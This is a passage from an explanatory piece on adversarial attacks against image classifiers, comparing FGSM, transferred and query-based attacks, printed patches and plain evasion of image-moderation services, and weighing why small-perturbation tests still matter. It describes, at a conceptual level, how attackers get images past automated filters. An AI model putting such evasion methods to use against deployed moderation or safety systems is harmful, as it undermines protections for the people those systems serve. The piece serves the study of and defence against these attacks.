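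The simplest attacker in their account submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. If the images are chosen at random and the classifier's error rate is e, this takes 1/e attempts on average. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has an error rate of 5.22%, so the attack takes about 19 attempts. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has an error rate of 12.86%, so it takes about eight. Adversarial training therefore makes this attack easier, even though it makes small perturbations harder to find.

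| Method | What the attacker needs | How the image changes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The weights and control of the pixel values | Every pixel, by at most ε |
| Transferred FGSM | A similar network and control of the pixel values | Every pixel, by at most ε |
| Query-based attack | Many outputs from the target | Whatever limit the attacker chooses |
| Patch or printed glasses | A way to place an object in the scene, and usually a network to design it on | A few pixels, by any amount |
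| Shift or rotation | A few attempts | Many pixels, often by large amounts |
| Plain evasion | Some knowledge of what the system catches | Anything that still serves the attacker's purpose |

Query-based attacks such as Square Attack do not need the model's weights, but they can require thousands of queries per image. A company can make these attacks harder by limiting or monitoring queries, but this does nothing against an attack prepared on a substitute network.

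FGSM can change every pixel, but only slightly, whereas a patch attack can change a small part of the image by a large amount. Kurakin and colleagues compare their own printed images with a patch attack by Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognition with printed glasses. A model could resist one of these attacks and fail completely against the other.

Evidence from industry suggests that many attackers use none of the research methods. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues draw on three case studies of deployed systems to argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff have given adversarial defences a low priority as a result. Companies can only study the attacks they detect, but the evidence still shows that attackers often succeed without gradients, which gives them little reason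 to learn a more difficult method.

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues reported that three commercial image-moderation services reversed some of their decisions after simple image edits. The edits required no gradients, substitute network or knowledge of the system. The tests show that such simple evasion is possible, but they don't measure how often people attempt it.

Studies that do use FGSM sometimes have to give the attacker a lot of access. For *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) built a small robot car that sends its camera frames to a server, which detects objects and returns steering commands. Their attacker has the detector's weights and access to the server's software, and alters each frame before detection. At ε = 0.04 on the 0–1 scale, FGSM reduced the detector's recall, the share of objects it finds,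 from 0.68 to 0.46, and PGD reduced it to 0.15. An attacker with this access could presumably alter the steering commands directly. In the same study, delaying the network traffic by 150 milliseconds, with no change to the images, made the car miss all three stop signs on the track.

### The case for testing small perturbations

Small perturbations can still matter to attackers who control a digital file and need people not to notice the change. For example, someone might want a photograph to pass an automatic filter and still look normal to viewers. Transfer makes this possible without the target's weights, and the printing experiment shows that attackers do not always need direct access to the file.

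A classifier that fails at 8/255 cannot be robust to an attacker who may make the same changes and others, so its failures are worth taking seriously even if no real attacker would choose that budget. Success at 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to patches or rotations that exceed the budget.

*Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* argues for studying small perturbations for a reason that has little to do with present attackers. A classifier can match human labels on almost every ordinary image and still differ from them on images found by deliberate search. The essay treats small perturbations as a clear case of a wider problem, because the right answer is rarely in dispute and the error is easy to measure. It compares this to the problem of getting more general AI systems to do what people intend.

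Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, argues that a change does not have to be imperceptible to threaten a real system, and studies attacks that keep an image's meaning without keeping its pixels close to the original. Such attacks are harder to standardise because a tester has to decide whether the meaning has stayed the same, often by asking people, while checking a pixel budget takes one subtraction. Pixel budgets are therefore useful for comparing models in the laboratory, but a developer protecting a particular product has to start from what its attackers can change and what they want to achieve.
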